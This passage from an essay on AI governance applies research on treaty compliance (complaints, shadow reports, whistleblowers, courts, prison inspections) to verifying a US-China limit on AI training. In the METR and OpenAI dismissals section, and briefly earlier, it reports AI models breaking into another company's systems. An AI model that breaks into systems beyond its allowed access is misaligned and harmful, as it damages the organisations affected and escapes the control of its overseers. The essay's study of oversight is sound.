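Politics also affects the FATF. In 2016 its evaluators gave the United States the lowest possible grade for its rules on revealing who owns companies, but the FATF never put the country on its grey list, although it has listed fellow members Turkey and South Africa.

An AI version would need companies to fill the banks' role. Chip makers and cloud companies could do it if they treated buyers in a listed country as a risk and demanded more checks before selling to them. That could hurt a country that imports its chips and needs foreign money for its data centres. It would do much less to the United States, where many of these companies are based, or to China, which makes some of its own chips. A list like the FATF's is therefore unlikely to hold either country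 to a limit on training, but it might stop a developer from escaping such a limit by moving to a country with weaker supervision.

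## Complaints, shadow reports and whistleblowers

State reports and the UPR follow a timetable, whether or not anyone suspects a violation. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) called this kind of checking "police patrol" oversight. The paper explained how the US Congress controls government agencies, and argued that Congress often prefers "fire alarm" oversight, which takes less of its time and effort. Citizens and interest groups watch the agencies that affect them, and Congress steps in when they complain. This works only if someone notices a violation and dares to report it.

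### When a treaty can rely on victims

Dai (2002), in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, asked why some treaties have inspectors while others rely on complaints. Dai argued that this depends on whether the victims of a violation can easily tell what happened and who did it, and whether their own governments want to protect them.

| | Victims' governments want to protect them | Victims' governments don't |
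|---|---|---|
| Victims can easily detect a violation | Trade: firms notice, and their governments bring the case | Human rights: victims notice, and campaign groups publicise it |
| Victims can't easily detect it | Nuclear weapons: an international agency inspects | Many environmental treaties: campaign groups investigate |

A prisoner knows that the police are torturing him, but they work for his own government. A country can secretly build a nuclear bomb without any effect its neighbours would notice until it tests one. South Africa, for example, kept its nuclear programme largely hidden for twenty years. Governments therefore pay the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect nuclear sites, but they have given the human rights committees very little power to investigate for themselves.

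Dai illustrates this argument with examples but doesn't test it statistically, and at least one treaty doesn't fit it. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, even though a secret germ laboratory is as hard for potential victims to notice as a secret bomb.

### Complaints, inquiries and shadow reports

Eight of the nine UN treaty bodies accept complaints from individuals, according to Schoner's *Quasi-Judicial Decisions*. The government must have agreed to the procedure before the events took place, and victims must normally have tried their own country's courts first. The Human Rights Committee takes about four years on average to publish a decision. If it finds a violation, it asks the government to explain within 180 days what it has done in response. The decisions aren't legally binding. By 2021 the committee had issued 44 decisions on Algeria, and Algeria had carried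 out none of them.

The Committee against Torture can open an inquiry without a named victim when it receives well-founded indications that a country practises torture systematically. The inquiry is confidential, committee members can visit only if the government agrees, and a state can opt out of the procedure when it joins the convention. In 2012 a campaign group, Alkarama, asked the committee to investigate Egypt. Egypt didn't let the members in, and in 2017 the committee published its conclusion, based on other evidence, that torture there was systematic.

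Groups can publish shadow reports without a victim's signature or a government's consent. Japan's first report to the Human Rights Committee, in 1980, was vague. Twelve Japanese groups obtained the second report before Japan submitted it in 1987 and published their own versions, Dai notes. In Nigeria, staff and volunteers from a group founded by two lawyers visited 65 prisons and published what they found. The Moscow Helsinki Group prepared 26 documents for an international review meeting in 1977 and 138 for the next one in 1980, when its founder, Yuri Orlov, was in a labour camp.

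### Whether complaints change anything

*Naming and Shaming in UN Treaty Bodies* (Schoner 2023), a working paper, examines countries where complaints seem least likely to help. It covers 56 states that accepted complaints to the Human Rights Committee but scored low on Fariss's scale of respect for people's physical safety. Victims had filed 984 complaints against 44 of these states. Of the 463 complaints about abuses such as torture, killing or disappearance, the committee upheld 398, found no violation in 14 and declared most of the rest inadmissible.

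Schoner's *Empowering your victims* argues that some of these governments accept complaints to impress the European Union.

Schoner compared each country with itself in other years, controlling for the previous year's score, war, population, national income, judicial independence and the strength of civil society. The long wait for a ruling helps the analysis, because a government can't easily predict when one will arrive, so rulings are unlikely to coincide with reforms it had already planned.

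Each ruling against a government was associated with a 0.024 improvement in its score in the same year, while filing a complaint had no detectable effect. The improvement came from cases in which a campaign group or lawyer represented the victim. Each of those rulings was associated with a gain of 0.039, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.004 for the rest. Schoner calls the effects short-lived. Scores stopped improving after the first year, but they didn't fall back.

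These estimates are small. Simmons and Creamer's estimate for another cycle of state reporting was about ten times as large as the estimate for one ruling. For the imaginary country with a 62% chance of a "frequent torture" score, a gain of 0.024 would lower that chance by about half a percentage point. The finding also stopped being statistically significant when Schoner controlled for criticism from other sources, although missing data made that test much weaker. Lawyers may also choose the cases that a government is most likely to act on, which would make their involvement look more useful than it is.

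Still, it makes sense that publicity matters when the committee can't force anyone to act. An Algerian group for families of the disappeared filed 15 complaints and passed the results to larger organisations and European officials. Its spokesperson told Schoner that the filings continue "to annoy Algeria as much as possible".

Governments can also retaliate against the people who complain. Steinert and Smidt (2025), in *The Backlash Against Civil Society Participation in International Organizations*, studied a different UN procedure, in which independent experts send governments public letters that name the people and groups concerned. Each extra letter to a government increased its repression of civil society groups by 6.5% of a standard deviation. Steinert and Smidt also surveyed groups named in the letters in 15 countries, and 66 replied. Many of these reported worse relations with their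 government afterwards, and very few reported better ones.

The letters might be a response to repression rather than a cause of it, so Steinert and Smidt used turnover among UN experts to separate the two explanations. New experts send fewer letters while they learn the job, regardless of how any one government behaves. But turnover is the same for every country in a given year, so a coincidental worldwide rise in repression could produce the same result. The survey and individual cases make that less likely to be the whole explanation. Algeria banned one of its oldest human rights groups, citing the "false information" it had sent to the UN experts. ISHR also describes governments that use arbitrary legal proceedings to obstruct campaigners.

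These results are compatible with Schoner's. A government could torture somewhat less after a ruling and still punish the group that helped bring the case. Punishing such groups threatens the procedure in the long run, because complaints seem to work only when they take part.

### Who would notice a breach of an AI agreement

Nobody has tested Dai's argument on AI, but its implications seem to differ from rule to rule. If a welfare office stops someone's benefits, they will notice the missing money but may not know that an AI model made the decision. Requiring the office to tell them would make them a potential complainant. A company can sometimes discover that a model has broken into its systems, and its government would have a reason to take up the case.

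A limit on training is most like the nuclear treaty, because a secret training run has no victim while it is under way. Even if the finished model later helps someone attack a hospital, the hospital may be unable to find out which model was used or who trained it. Such a limit therefore needs inspectors, by Dai's reasoning.

Some people would know about the run, however. Ten thousand H100 chips, enough to reach 10²⁵ operations in about a month, would draw roughly 14 megawatts with their cooling and other equipment, more than ten thousand American homes use. The power company would see the demand, and the supplier would know it had sold the chips. Neither could easily tell whether the chips were being used for a forbidden training run, for a permitted one, or to answer customers' questions, but the engineers could.

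Suppliers also have little reason to speak up. Dai points out that in some debtor countries, banks and state-owned firms can see that the government is breaking its agreement with the IMF but keep quiet because the agreed measures hurt them too. Similarly, a power company that reported a large data centre would risk losing a valuable customer. An AI agreement would probably have to require suppliers to report sales and power use routinely, rather than rely on them to volunteer evidence of violations.

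Suppose 200 staff members know about a forbidden run and each has a 1% chance per year of telling an outside authority. If they decide independently, there is an 87% chance that at least one talks within a year. The developer could cut this to 18% by letting only 20 people know, or by making each of the 200 a tenth as likely to talk. In practice people don't decide independently, because everyone in the office sees what happens to the first person who speaks.

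### How the law protects AI staff

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) that the law gave him little help, because ordinary American whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, and the dangers that worried AI staff weren't illegal. When they wrote in August 2026, Congress was still considering proposals for a federal law on AI whistleblowers.

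An AI agreement could partly fix this if the United States wrote the agreed limit into its own law. An engineer who reported a breach would then be reporting a violation of the law, possibly a crime, and existing whistleblower protections would be more likely to apply. A political understanding like the one between Trump and Xi would not change US law by itself.

California goes further than federal law. Under an act that took effect in January 2026, developers of the most advanced models may not punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. The act's special protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, and only if they report to the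 state attorney general, a federal authority or someone suitable inside the company. It would not cover an engineer who told a foreign inspector or a journalist.

The EU's 2019 directive on whistleblowers is broader. It protects contractors and people who work for suppliers as well as employees, and in some circumstances people who go to the press. The AI Act extends the directive to reports of breaches of the Act, and this protection was due to apply from August 2026. The directive does not cover classified information, and a government that broke an AI agreement would probably classify the project.

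In 2019 China's State Council called for large rewards and strict protection for people who report serious violations to market regulators. That could help an engineer who tells Beijing that a company is breaking Chinese rules, but it would do little for one who tells an international body that Beijing is breaking an agreement. China's laws on state secrets and espionage could make that report a serious crime. American law is also harsh on people who disclose classified information, so insiders would find it hard to report on either government's secret projects.

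### The OpenAI dismissals

A dispute at OpenAI shows how vulnerable inside sources can be even when their job is to talk to outsiders. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI asked METR to investigate. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company, and Mikita Balesni also worked on OpenAI's investigation. METR published its report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team.

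OpenAI said that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not publish the details. It also did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident (Forlini 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

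The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it had fired him for the way he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email, which it had given her access to for recruiting. She said she had asked the IT department to remove that access, but it hadn't. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter on 8 October, they denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's latest model to the press and said they worried that the company might use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access.

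Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have had good reasons that it can't discuss, and companies do have to protect their secrets. Either way, the case could frighten an employee who is deciding whether to speak to an inspector. Korbak says he lost his job over how he worked with an auditor that OpenAI had invited. Someone who contacted an inspector without the company's approval would have much less protection.

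An AI agreement could reduce this risk by specifying what staff may tell inspectors, and by requiring companies to give an independent body written reasons before dismissing anyone who has dealt with inspectors. Companies could still dismiss people for real misconduct, but colleagues would have some way to know whether that was the reason.

### What the Soviet defectors revealed

The Soviet Union joined the biological weapons convention and then expanded its programme, hiding much of it behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Even the victims and their families couldn't raise the alarm, because they didn't know where the disease had come from. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them.

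American intelligence suspected a weapons accident but couldn't prove it. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to France. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992. Satellite photographs couldn't show what a laboratory was growing, but the two men could explain which laboratories worked on which diseases, how far the work had got and how officials disguised it.

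The convention had been in force for more than fourteen years when Pasechnik defected. The programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height, so the chance that a given employee would get out and describe it in any one year was probably below one in 100,000. Many employees knew only their own part of the work, and nearly all lived behind closed borders.

AI engineers change jobs and travel far more freely than Soviet scientists did, at least while they work for private companies, so a secret might come out much sooner. It would need to, because at METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task that models can complete grows about fifteenfold in fourteen months. But a government could bring back many of the conditions that kept Soviet scientists quiet by moving its AI training into a closed military project.

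Pasechnik's information was also hard to act on because the convention gave the United States and Britain no right to inspect. They confronted Moscow and negotiated visits to several sites, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had violated the convention, but the two countries never got into the main military laboratories. An AI agreement could let a credible report from an insider trigger an inspection within days. Since a government might invent such a report to get into a rival's laboratory, inspectors would first have to compare it with other evidence, such as chip deliveries and power use.

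## Courts, voters and activists at home

Vladimir Pasechnik had to leave the Soviet Union to expose its germ weapons, because no judge there would have ordered the army to stop making them. In many other countries, people can challenge a treaty violation in court or report it to a newspaper or a member of parliament. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, Simmons (2009) argued that this is mainly how human rights treaties work, because the people whose rights are at stake care enough to enforce them and other governments rarely do.

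Simmons describes three ways a human rights treaty can influence a government through domestic politics. A treaty can change the national agenda, because the government has to decide whether to ratify it and then what to do about it. It can give people a claim in court, if treaties count as law in their country and the judges are reasonably independent. And it can make campaigning more worthwhile, because activists can point to a promise their government has made and win over lawyers and others who might not have joined them otherwise.

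In Japan, women's groups and a few sympathetic members of parliament used the convention on discrimination against women to press for fairer employment laws. In Colombia, campaigners relied on the same convention in a 2006 case that created an exception to the abortion ban for cases where the mother's life is at risk. Israeli lawyers cited the torture convention in a case their Supreme Court decided in 1999. The court ruled that interrogators had no legal authority to use "moderate physical pressure", though those who faced prosecution could still plead necessity.

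### Motive and means

Simmons expects treaties about political rights and torture to have the most effect in countries that are neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies. The effect should be smaller in stable democracies, where people can demand their rights but already have most of them, and in stable autocracies, where people have good reason to demand more rights but almost no chance of getting them.

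As a hypothetical example, suppose a campaign's members give up time and safety that they value at 20 units, and a treaty raises any campaign's chance of success by a quarter.

| | Value of winning | Chance without treaty | Expected value without treaty | Expected value with treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable autocracy | 100 | 2% | 2 | 2.5 |
| Country in between | 60 | 30% | 18 | 22.5 |
| Stable democracy | 10 | 60% | 6 | 7.5 |

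Only in the country in between does the treaty make the campaign worth its cost.

Simmons also expects a treaty to have less effect the more it interferes with a government's central political goals. Most governments can send more girls to school without risking their hold on power, but many believe they need to frighten their opponents to stay in power.

### What Simmons found

Simmons compared each country with itself over time and controlled for changes that affected all countries in the same year. To address selection effects, she also used factors that influence ratification but shouldn't otherwise affect how a government treats people. For example, governments are more likely to ratify when others in their region have done so, and less likely when their constitution makes ratification difficult. If ratification driven by these factors is still associated with better treatment, the government's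 good intentions are less likely to explain the improvement.

This method fails if the pressures affect conduct other than through ratification. Much of Latin America was leaving military rule at about the time it ratified the torture convention, so a country whose neighbours were ratifying may have had other reasons to torture less.

The results differed by treaty. Countries that ratified the covenant on civil and political rights interfered less with religious practice, but their trials became hardly any fairer. Ratifying the women's convention was associated with better access to education, jobs and reproductive health care, especially in secular states. Child labour fell in countries that ratified the children's convention. Ratifying the torture convention was associated with less torture in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies, as the theory predicted.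 Chilton and Posner's later tests found no robust benefit from ratification, but they didn't look at those countries separately.

Simmons calls these results correlations, though she thinks the treaties probably caused some of the improvement. She also says that democracy, peace and economic development would do much for human rights on their own.

A treaty can make torture politically riskier for a government only if people object when the government breaks it. Simmons (2012), in *Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights*, reported an experiment in the United States and Colombia. She asked people whether their country should follow rules against the psychological abuse of detainees, even if that made intelligence harder to collect. A random half also read that the torture convention outlaws such abuse and that their country had ratified it. This information raised the share who said yes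 from 56% to 67% in the United States and from 37% to 50% in Colombia.

These are large differences for one sentence to make, but the respondents were students, academics and people at international relations conferences, who probably respect treaties more than most voters do. No respondents were told instead that a national law banned the abuse, so the experiment can't show whether a treaty has any more influence than an ordinary law.

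### The case against Simmons

In *Justice Lost!*, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2007) studied the governments that most needed to change, those with extensive political imprisonment or worse when they ratified the torture convention or the civil and political covenant. They checked these governments' records from one to fifteen years later and found no clear effect of either treaty at any point in that period. Governments with the worst possible score had about a 50% chance of improving at all, whether or not they had ratified.

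Simmons accepts this for stable dictatorships. But about a fifth of the states in that sample were repressive democracies, where, under her theory, a treaty has a better chance of helping. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui found no clear benefit there either, but their estimates are imprecise. One year after ratification, the results are compatible with the torture convention cutting the odds of a worse score by over a third or raising them by over half. So treaties may help some repressive countries, but the benefit is too uncertain to rely on.

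Hollyer and Rosendorff's theory is a bigger problem for Simmons's argument. If some dictators ratify to show opponents that they will hold on to power at any cost, a treaty could discourage the campaigns it is supposed to encourage. Simmons replied that dictators who wanted to look ruthless would publicise their torture, whereas nearly all deny it. This reply isn't decisive, because opponents usually know about the torture whatever the government tells foreigners. But she also pointed out that the theory works only if people at home take the treaty seriously, which is a large part of her own argument.

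The law professor Eric Posner wrote in *The Twilight of Human Rights Law* (2014) that treaties may have improved a few outcomes "by a small, possibly trivial amount". He argued that if domestic pressure can force a government to respect rights, it will do so without a treaty, and if it can't, a treaty won't help. Simmons replied in *What's Right with Human Rights* that many governments fall between those cases and that a treaty can add to the pressure on them. Her argument is stronger, because Posner's assumes that a treaty adds no pressure, which is the point in dispute.

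Posner's stronger objection was that Simmons had tested only a handful of treaty provisions. Governments may comply more with provisions that are easy to measure, because others would notice a violation, and those are also the provisions researchers can study. Simmons mostly answered by asking what better research Posner would propose.

In *Ersatz Treaties*, Swaine (2012) asked what a treaty adds that a country couldn't get from its own statutes or constitution. Simmons answered that treaties and domestic law reinforce each other. She, Zachary Elkins and Tom Ginsburg had found that countries that ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights later wrote constitutions more like it, and that both the treaty and the constitution were linked to better conduct.

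Swaine's question is easier to answer for AI. A country gets the full benefit of banning torture even if no other country does, but it may fall behind if it is the only one to limit AI training. Its parliament might therefore pass the limit only if a treaty committed its rivals to the same one.

### When victims go to court

Judges can't enforce a treaty unless someone brings a case. Powell and Staton, in *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violation*, built a model in which a victim of the government sues only if:

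chance that the courts are effective > cost of suing ÷ (value of what the victim lost × share a court could restore)

A court is "effective" if its judges can constrain the government. If suing costs a fifth of what the victim lost, and a court could restore half of the loss, the victim will sue only if the chance that the court is effective is above 40%. A government can ratify a treaty and keep torturing with little to fear from lawsuits when the chance is lower than that, but a government determined to torture does better to stay out of the treaty when it is higher.

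Powell and Staton tested this on the torture convention from 1987 to 2000, using five measures of how effective a country's courts were. One was the share of the country's money held in banks, on the theory that people who don't trust courts to enforce contracts prefer cash. By this measure, the estimated chance that a country both ratified in full and tortured systematically was 63% with weak courts and 44% with strong ones. The other four measures also linked stronger courts to a lower chance, though one result was too weak to rule out chance variation.

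They found much less support for the idea that effective courts keep governments from joining the treaty. The United States may have found a middle way by ratifying the torture convention with conditions that tied the definition of cruel treatment to its own Constitution, so its judges had little new to enforce.

Voters seem to be a less reliable check than judges. Among democracies that ratified the torture convention, 78% tortured someone in the year they ratified. Powell and Staton note that majorities who feel threatened are often willing to tolerate repression. But democracies were less likely to torture systematically even after accounting for their courts, so elections may help. Voters might also tolerate their government breaking an AI agreement if it told them a rival was already cheating.

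### Leaders who fear losing power

A treaty that encourages people to protest can also give a nervous leader a reason to crack down. Conrad and Ritter (2011), in *Tenure, Treaties, and Torture*, set this danger against the greater risk of ending up in court. In their model, a leader chooses these levels of repression:

without a treaty: (k − 1)s ÷ k(1 + c)²

with a treaty: b + (k − 1)s ÷ k(1 + c + e)²

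Here *s* is the leader's chance of staying in power if protesters get nothing, *k* is the factor by which giving in to them would reduce that chance, and *c* is the chance of costly litigation. The treaty adds *e* to the chance of litigation and *b* to the protesters' chance of success.

Suppose giving in would halve the leader's chance of survival (k = 2), and that c = 0.2, e = 0.1 and b = 0.02. For a leader with a 90% chance of staying in power, the treaty lowers repression from 0.313 to 0.286, about 8%. For a leader with a 20% chance, it raises repression from 0.069 to 0.079, about 14%. Court cases may take years, so they worry secure leaders more than insecure ones, whose main concern is the protesters they already face.

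Conrad and Ritter then examined torture in 161 countries from 1990 to 2004. The torture convention was associated with less torture under secure leaders and had no clear effect under insecure ones. They didn't find the increase in torture that the model predicts under insecure leaders, but even the least secure leader in their data had a 75% chance of keeping power.

This doesn't fit easily with Simmons's theory, because leaders often lose power in the unsettled countries where she expects treaties to have the most effect. Both could be right if, for instance, treaties work best under a popular president in a new democracy, but neither study tested that.

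The finding probably applies to some AI rules more than others. A government that fears an uprising has an obvious reason to use AI to identify protesters, and a treaty against such surveillance might not restrain it. Training a large model does not in itself suppress protests, so a leader's fear of protest is a weaker predictor of whether they would respect a limit on training.

### What a court can prove

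Even independent judges need evidence, and Yonatan Lupu argued in *Best Evidence* (2013) that this explains why the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has worked for some rights and not others. He found that joining the covenant improved respect for the freedoms of speech, association, assembly and religion but did not reduce torture, killings or disappearances.

Torture and disappearances are usually harder to prove in court than censorship or restrictions on religion. A government that bans a newspaper usually has to issue an order, which the editor can show to a judge. A government that refuses to register a church has to send a letter or leave the application unanswered. Torture happens in a closed room, where the only witnesses may be the victim and the people responsible. The police can hold a prisoner until the bruises fade, and after a disappearance there may be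 no body.

Lupu's explanation seems better than the one suggested by Simmons's point about political goals, that governments might be more determined to keep torturing than to keep censoring. A free press and free assembly can threaten a government too, and those rights improved. Lupu's explanation doesn't account for unfair trials, though. They leave plenty of records, yet Simmons found that trials hardly became fairer. Perhaps judges are bad at policing a violation in which other judges take part.

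### An agreement that binds one side more

Nobody has studied how courts would enforce an AI agreement, but this research suggests that an agreement that relied on domestic enforcement would bind open societies more tightly than closed ones.

Suppose the United States and China both agreed not to train models using more than 10²⁵ operations, and Congress wrote the limit into law. If an American company broke it, a prosecutor could take the company to court, a judge could demand its records and newspapers could report the case. This might happen even if the president wanted the training to go ahead. China would have no comparable way to stop a training run that its leadership wanted. An American senator could reasonably object that the United States had promised more than it was getting in return.

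The American side of this comparison is weaker than it looks. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that some treaties have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out. American courts can also dismiss cases to protect state secrets, as they did when Khaled El-Masri, a German citizen, sued the former head of the CIA over his secret detention and alleged torture in Afghanistan. They might well dismiss a lawsuit about a classified AI project for the same reason.

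China's domestic channels are also stronger than many foreigners assume. Since 1990 its citizens have been able to sue government agencies, and they now bring hundreds of thousands of cases a year, although they lose most of them. In 2019 a law lecturer, Guo Bing, sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou that required visitors to use facial recognition, and the court ordered the park to delete his facial data. Public prosecutors can sue companies that misuse personal data and agencies that neglect certain duties, such as protecting the environment.

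Chinese regulators have even more power over companies. Providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion have to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. In 2022 the internet regulator fined the ride-hailing company DiDi about 8 billion yuan (roughly $1.2 billion) for breaking data laws. If Beijing wanted to enforce a training limit on its companies, it could probably do so at least as quickly as Washington, and without years of appeals.

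But these channels mostly help China's leaders control companies and local officials, and no one can use them to control the leaders. The courts answer to the Communist Party, and in 2015 the police detained or questioned about 300 human rights lawyers and activists. The Chinese government signed the civil and political covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it.

China would also have complaints, because an American promise may last only until the next presidential election. The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits, and no American court stopped the withdrawal. So negotiators on each side may worry that nobody inside the other country can hold its government to an agreement.

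For these reasons, a limit on training shouldn't rely on either country's courts as its main safeguard. Such a limit also affects national security, where Simmons's theory predicts treaties will have the least effect. Domestic enforcement would be more useful for rules about companies and civil agencies, such as how a welfare office uses AI, because a rival government has less reason to care whether both countries enforce those rules equally.

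### Duties that leave a trace

Lupu's finding suggests which AI duties judges could enforce. The main question is what someone would have to show them.

| Duty on a developer | Evidence a court would need |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | The company's website |
| Register large data centres | The register, and proof that a missing one exists |
| Report serious incidents within a set time | Proof of the incident and of when staff learned of it |
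| Stay below a training limit | Chip records or testimony from engineers |
| Stay out of forbidden military projects | Classified files |

California already imposes versions of two of these. The act that protects some AI whistleblowers also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

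A judge can easily tell whether a safety plan exists, but it is much harder to tell whether engineers followed it before a launch. If Posner is right that governments favour the provisions that others can measure, companies may likewise publish excellent plans that have little effect.

Registration is more promising because it can make a secret violation easier to prove. Prosecutors only need to find a data centre to show that a company failed to register it, whereas proving that the company broke a training limit requires finding out what its chips were doing. An agreement could make failure to register a serious offence in itself, with a penalty too large for a company to accept in exchange for secrecy.

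### Suing AI companies without a treaty

Activists are already trying to restrain AI developers in court without a treaty to cite. On 12 November 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

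It is easy to prove that the leaders gave those warnings, because they did so in public. It is harder to persuade a judge that developing advanced AI is unfair enough to stop. Judges may well think that Congress should decide such a large question. Private groups that sue under California's unfair competition law must also show that they lost money or property, though the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that staff time spent responding to a threat can count.

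A training limit written into law would make such a case much simpler. California's unfair competition law also covers business practices that break other laws, so unless the new law ruled out private suits, the nonprofits could argue simply that a company had exceeded the limit. They wouldn't have to persuade a judge that advanced AI is dangerous, because lawmakers would already have settled that question.

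If the companies fail to get the case dismissed, the nonprofits can demand internal documents and question executives under oath. This is an advantage over torture cases, because a developer needs detailed records of what its chips are doing to run them. Even if the nonprofits lose, the documents could attract press coverage and give lawmakers evidence to act on, which is how Simmons expects litigation to work when a court can't force compliance.

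But the nonprofits knew whom to sue and what those companies were building, because the companies advertise it. Someone who wanted to challenge a secret training run would need enough evidence to start a case, and a judge would not order anyone to hand over more until the case had begun.

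## Visits to prisons: the intrusive part of the human rights system

Prison inspectors can visit without a court case or even a suspicion. This appealed to the Government of Costa Rica (1991), which proposed a worldwide system of prison visits. It argued that only people who have already become victims can bring a complaint, whereas regular visits might prevent torture. The idea came from Jean-Jacques Gautier, a Swiss banker, who took it from the Red Cross's visits to prisoners of war.

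In 2002 the UN adopted the Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture, a version of Costa Rica's proposal. The Protocol took effect in June 2006, and 96 countries had joined by its twentieth anniversary, according to the Australian Commonwealth Ombudsman's *20 years of OPCAT* (2026).

### Consent given in advance

When the torture committee wanted to investigate Egypt, the Egyptian government could keep its members out. But a state that ratifies the United Nations' *Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture* (2002) must admit a UN subcommittee to any place under its control that people aren't free to leave. The inspectors decide which places to see and whom to interview, and they can hold the interviews without witnesses. The government must also tell them how many people it is detaining and where.

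A government can object only to a visit to a particular place, and only for urgent reasons, such as a riot, that temporarily prevent the visit. Declaring a state of emergency isn't enough. Officials may not punish anyone for giving the inspectors information, "whether true or false". Governments can still reject an individual outside expert on the team. When they ratify, they can also postpone either the international or the national part of the system for three years, or five with the torture committee's permission.

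The subcommittee has 25 independent members. In 2024 it visited eight countries, went into more than 170 places of detention and interviewed more than 3,800 people, according to its *Eighteenth annual report of the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture* (2025). At that rate it would visit each of the 94 countries then party to the treaty about once every 12 years. It sees about 21 places per trip, so a police station in a country with 200 places of detention could expect a visit about once every 110 years. In 2025 the UN's cash shortage cut the number of visits from the eight planned to four, according to UN Geneva's *Vice-Chair of the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture Presents Annual Report* (2026).

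The Protocol therefore also requires each state to set up an independent visiting body with much the same powers. France ratified the Protocol in 2008, but the subcommittee didn't schedule its first visit there until May 2026, when it planned to inspect some sites jointly with the French body, according to Scoop's *France*. Meanwhile, the French body usually visited more than a hundred places a year. At the end of 2024, though, 15 of the 94 parties had no recognised national body, and some of those states were more than ten years late.

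### European and Red Cross inspectors

The European Committee for the Prevention of Torture, created by a 1987 treaty, has similar powers and uses them far more often. According to the Council of Europe's *35th General Report* (2026), it made 22 visits in 2025, or roughly one for every two countries it covered. It can also move quickly. In April 2025, its inspectors visited police stations and prisons in Istanbul less than three weeks after the arrest of the city's mayor set off mass protests.

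The International Committee of the Red Cross, a private Swiss organisation with a role in the laws of war, has visited prisoners for over a century. The Geneva Conventions oblige governments to let it see prisoners of war and interned civilians in wars between states. In civil wars and in peacetime it has to ask permission, and it normally insists on seeing every prisoner, talking to them in private and being allowed to return.

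| Inspectors | Consent | Notice | Publication of findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN subcommittee | Once, on ratifying | Government knows the dates, but inspectors choose the sites | If the state asks, or as a penalty |
| National bodies | Once, on ratifying | Many can arrive unannounced | Annual reports are public |
| European committee | Once, on ratifying | Must announce a visit to the country, then can enter any site at any time | If the state agrees, or a public statement as a penalty |
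| Red Cross | Required in wars between states, otherwise negotiated | Usually arranged with the authorities | Almost never |

### Whether visits reduce torture

In *Does Torture Prevention Work?* (2016), Richard Carver and Lisa Handley studied torture and its prevention in 16 countries over 30 years. They explained on the blog International Law Observer that they didn't use the existing torture indices because they found too many false changes in them. They built their own score from how often, how widely and how severely people were tortured, checking the annual human rights reports against other documents and interviews. They then scored more than 60 preventive measures, in law and in practice, and looked at which ones were associated with less torture.

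Safeguards in the first hours of detention had the strongest link to less torture, provided that the police followed them. These safeguards include telling a prisoner's family about the arrest and letting the prisoner see a lawyer and a doctor. Prosecuting torturers and monitoring places of detention were also linked to less torture, while complaints procedures had no measurable effect.

The study has serious weaknesses. Petersen, in *Factor interaction in prevention of torture*, points out that Carver and Handley didn't analyse how the measures affect one another. If inspectors persuade the police to call prisoners' families sooner, for instance, the study attributes the benefit to the safeguard rather than the visits. It could also overstate the effect of visits, because a government that has decided to give up torture may adopt safeguards, prosecutions and visits at once. And since the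 same research produced the scores for torture and for prevention, a researcher who thought a country was improving might have scored it too generously on both.

The Association for the Prevention of Torture (APT), which Gautier founded to campaign for visits, commissioned the study but has been candid about the study's limits. The research was not designed to test the Protocol, and only two of the 16 countries had a working national body under it, for only part of the period.

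The Protocol's own effect would be hard to test, and nobody seems to have done so convincingly. One reason is selection, since countries that accept visits clearly differ from those that don't. At the end of 2024, 21 of the 23 countries in the UN's Eastern European group had joined (all except Russia and Belarus), compared with only 13 of the more than fifty in the Asia-Pacific group. But members don't all have good records. Afghanistan and South Sudan are members, and neither had set up a national body by the end of 2024. Selection could therefore make the Protocol look either more or less effective than it is.

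The Protocol did create one fair test by requiring the subcommittee to choose the first countries to visit by lot. The subcommittee drew the Maldives, Mauritius and Sweden, which are far too few to show anything. Every member of the Council of Europe has joined the European committee's treaty, so there are almost no other European countries to compare them with.

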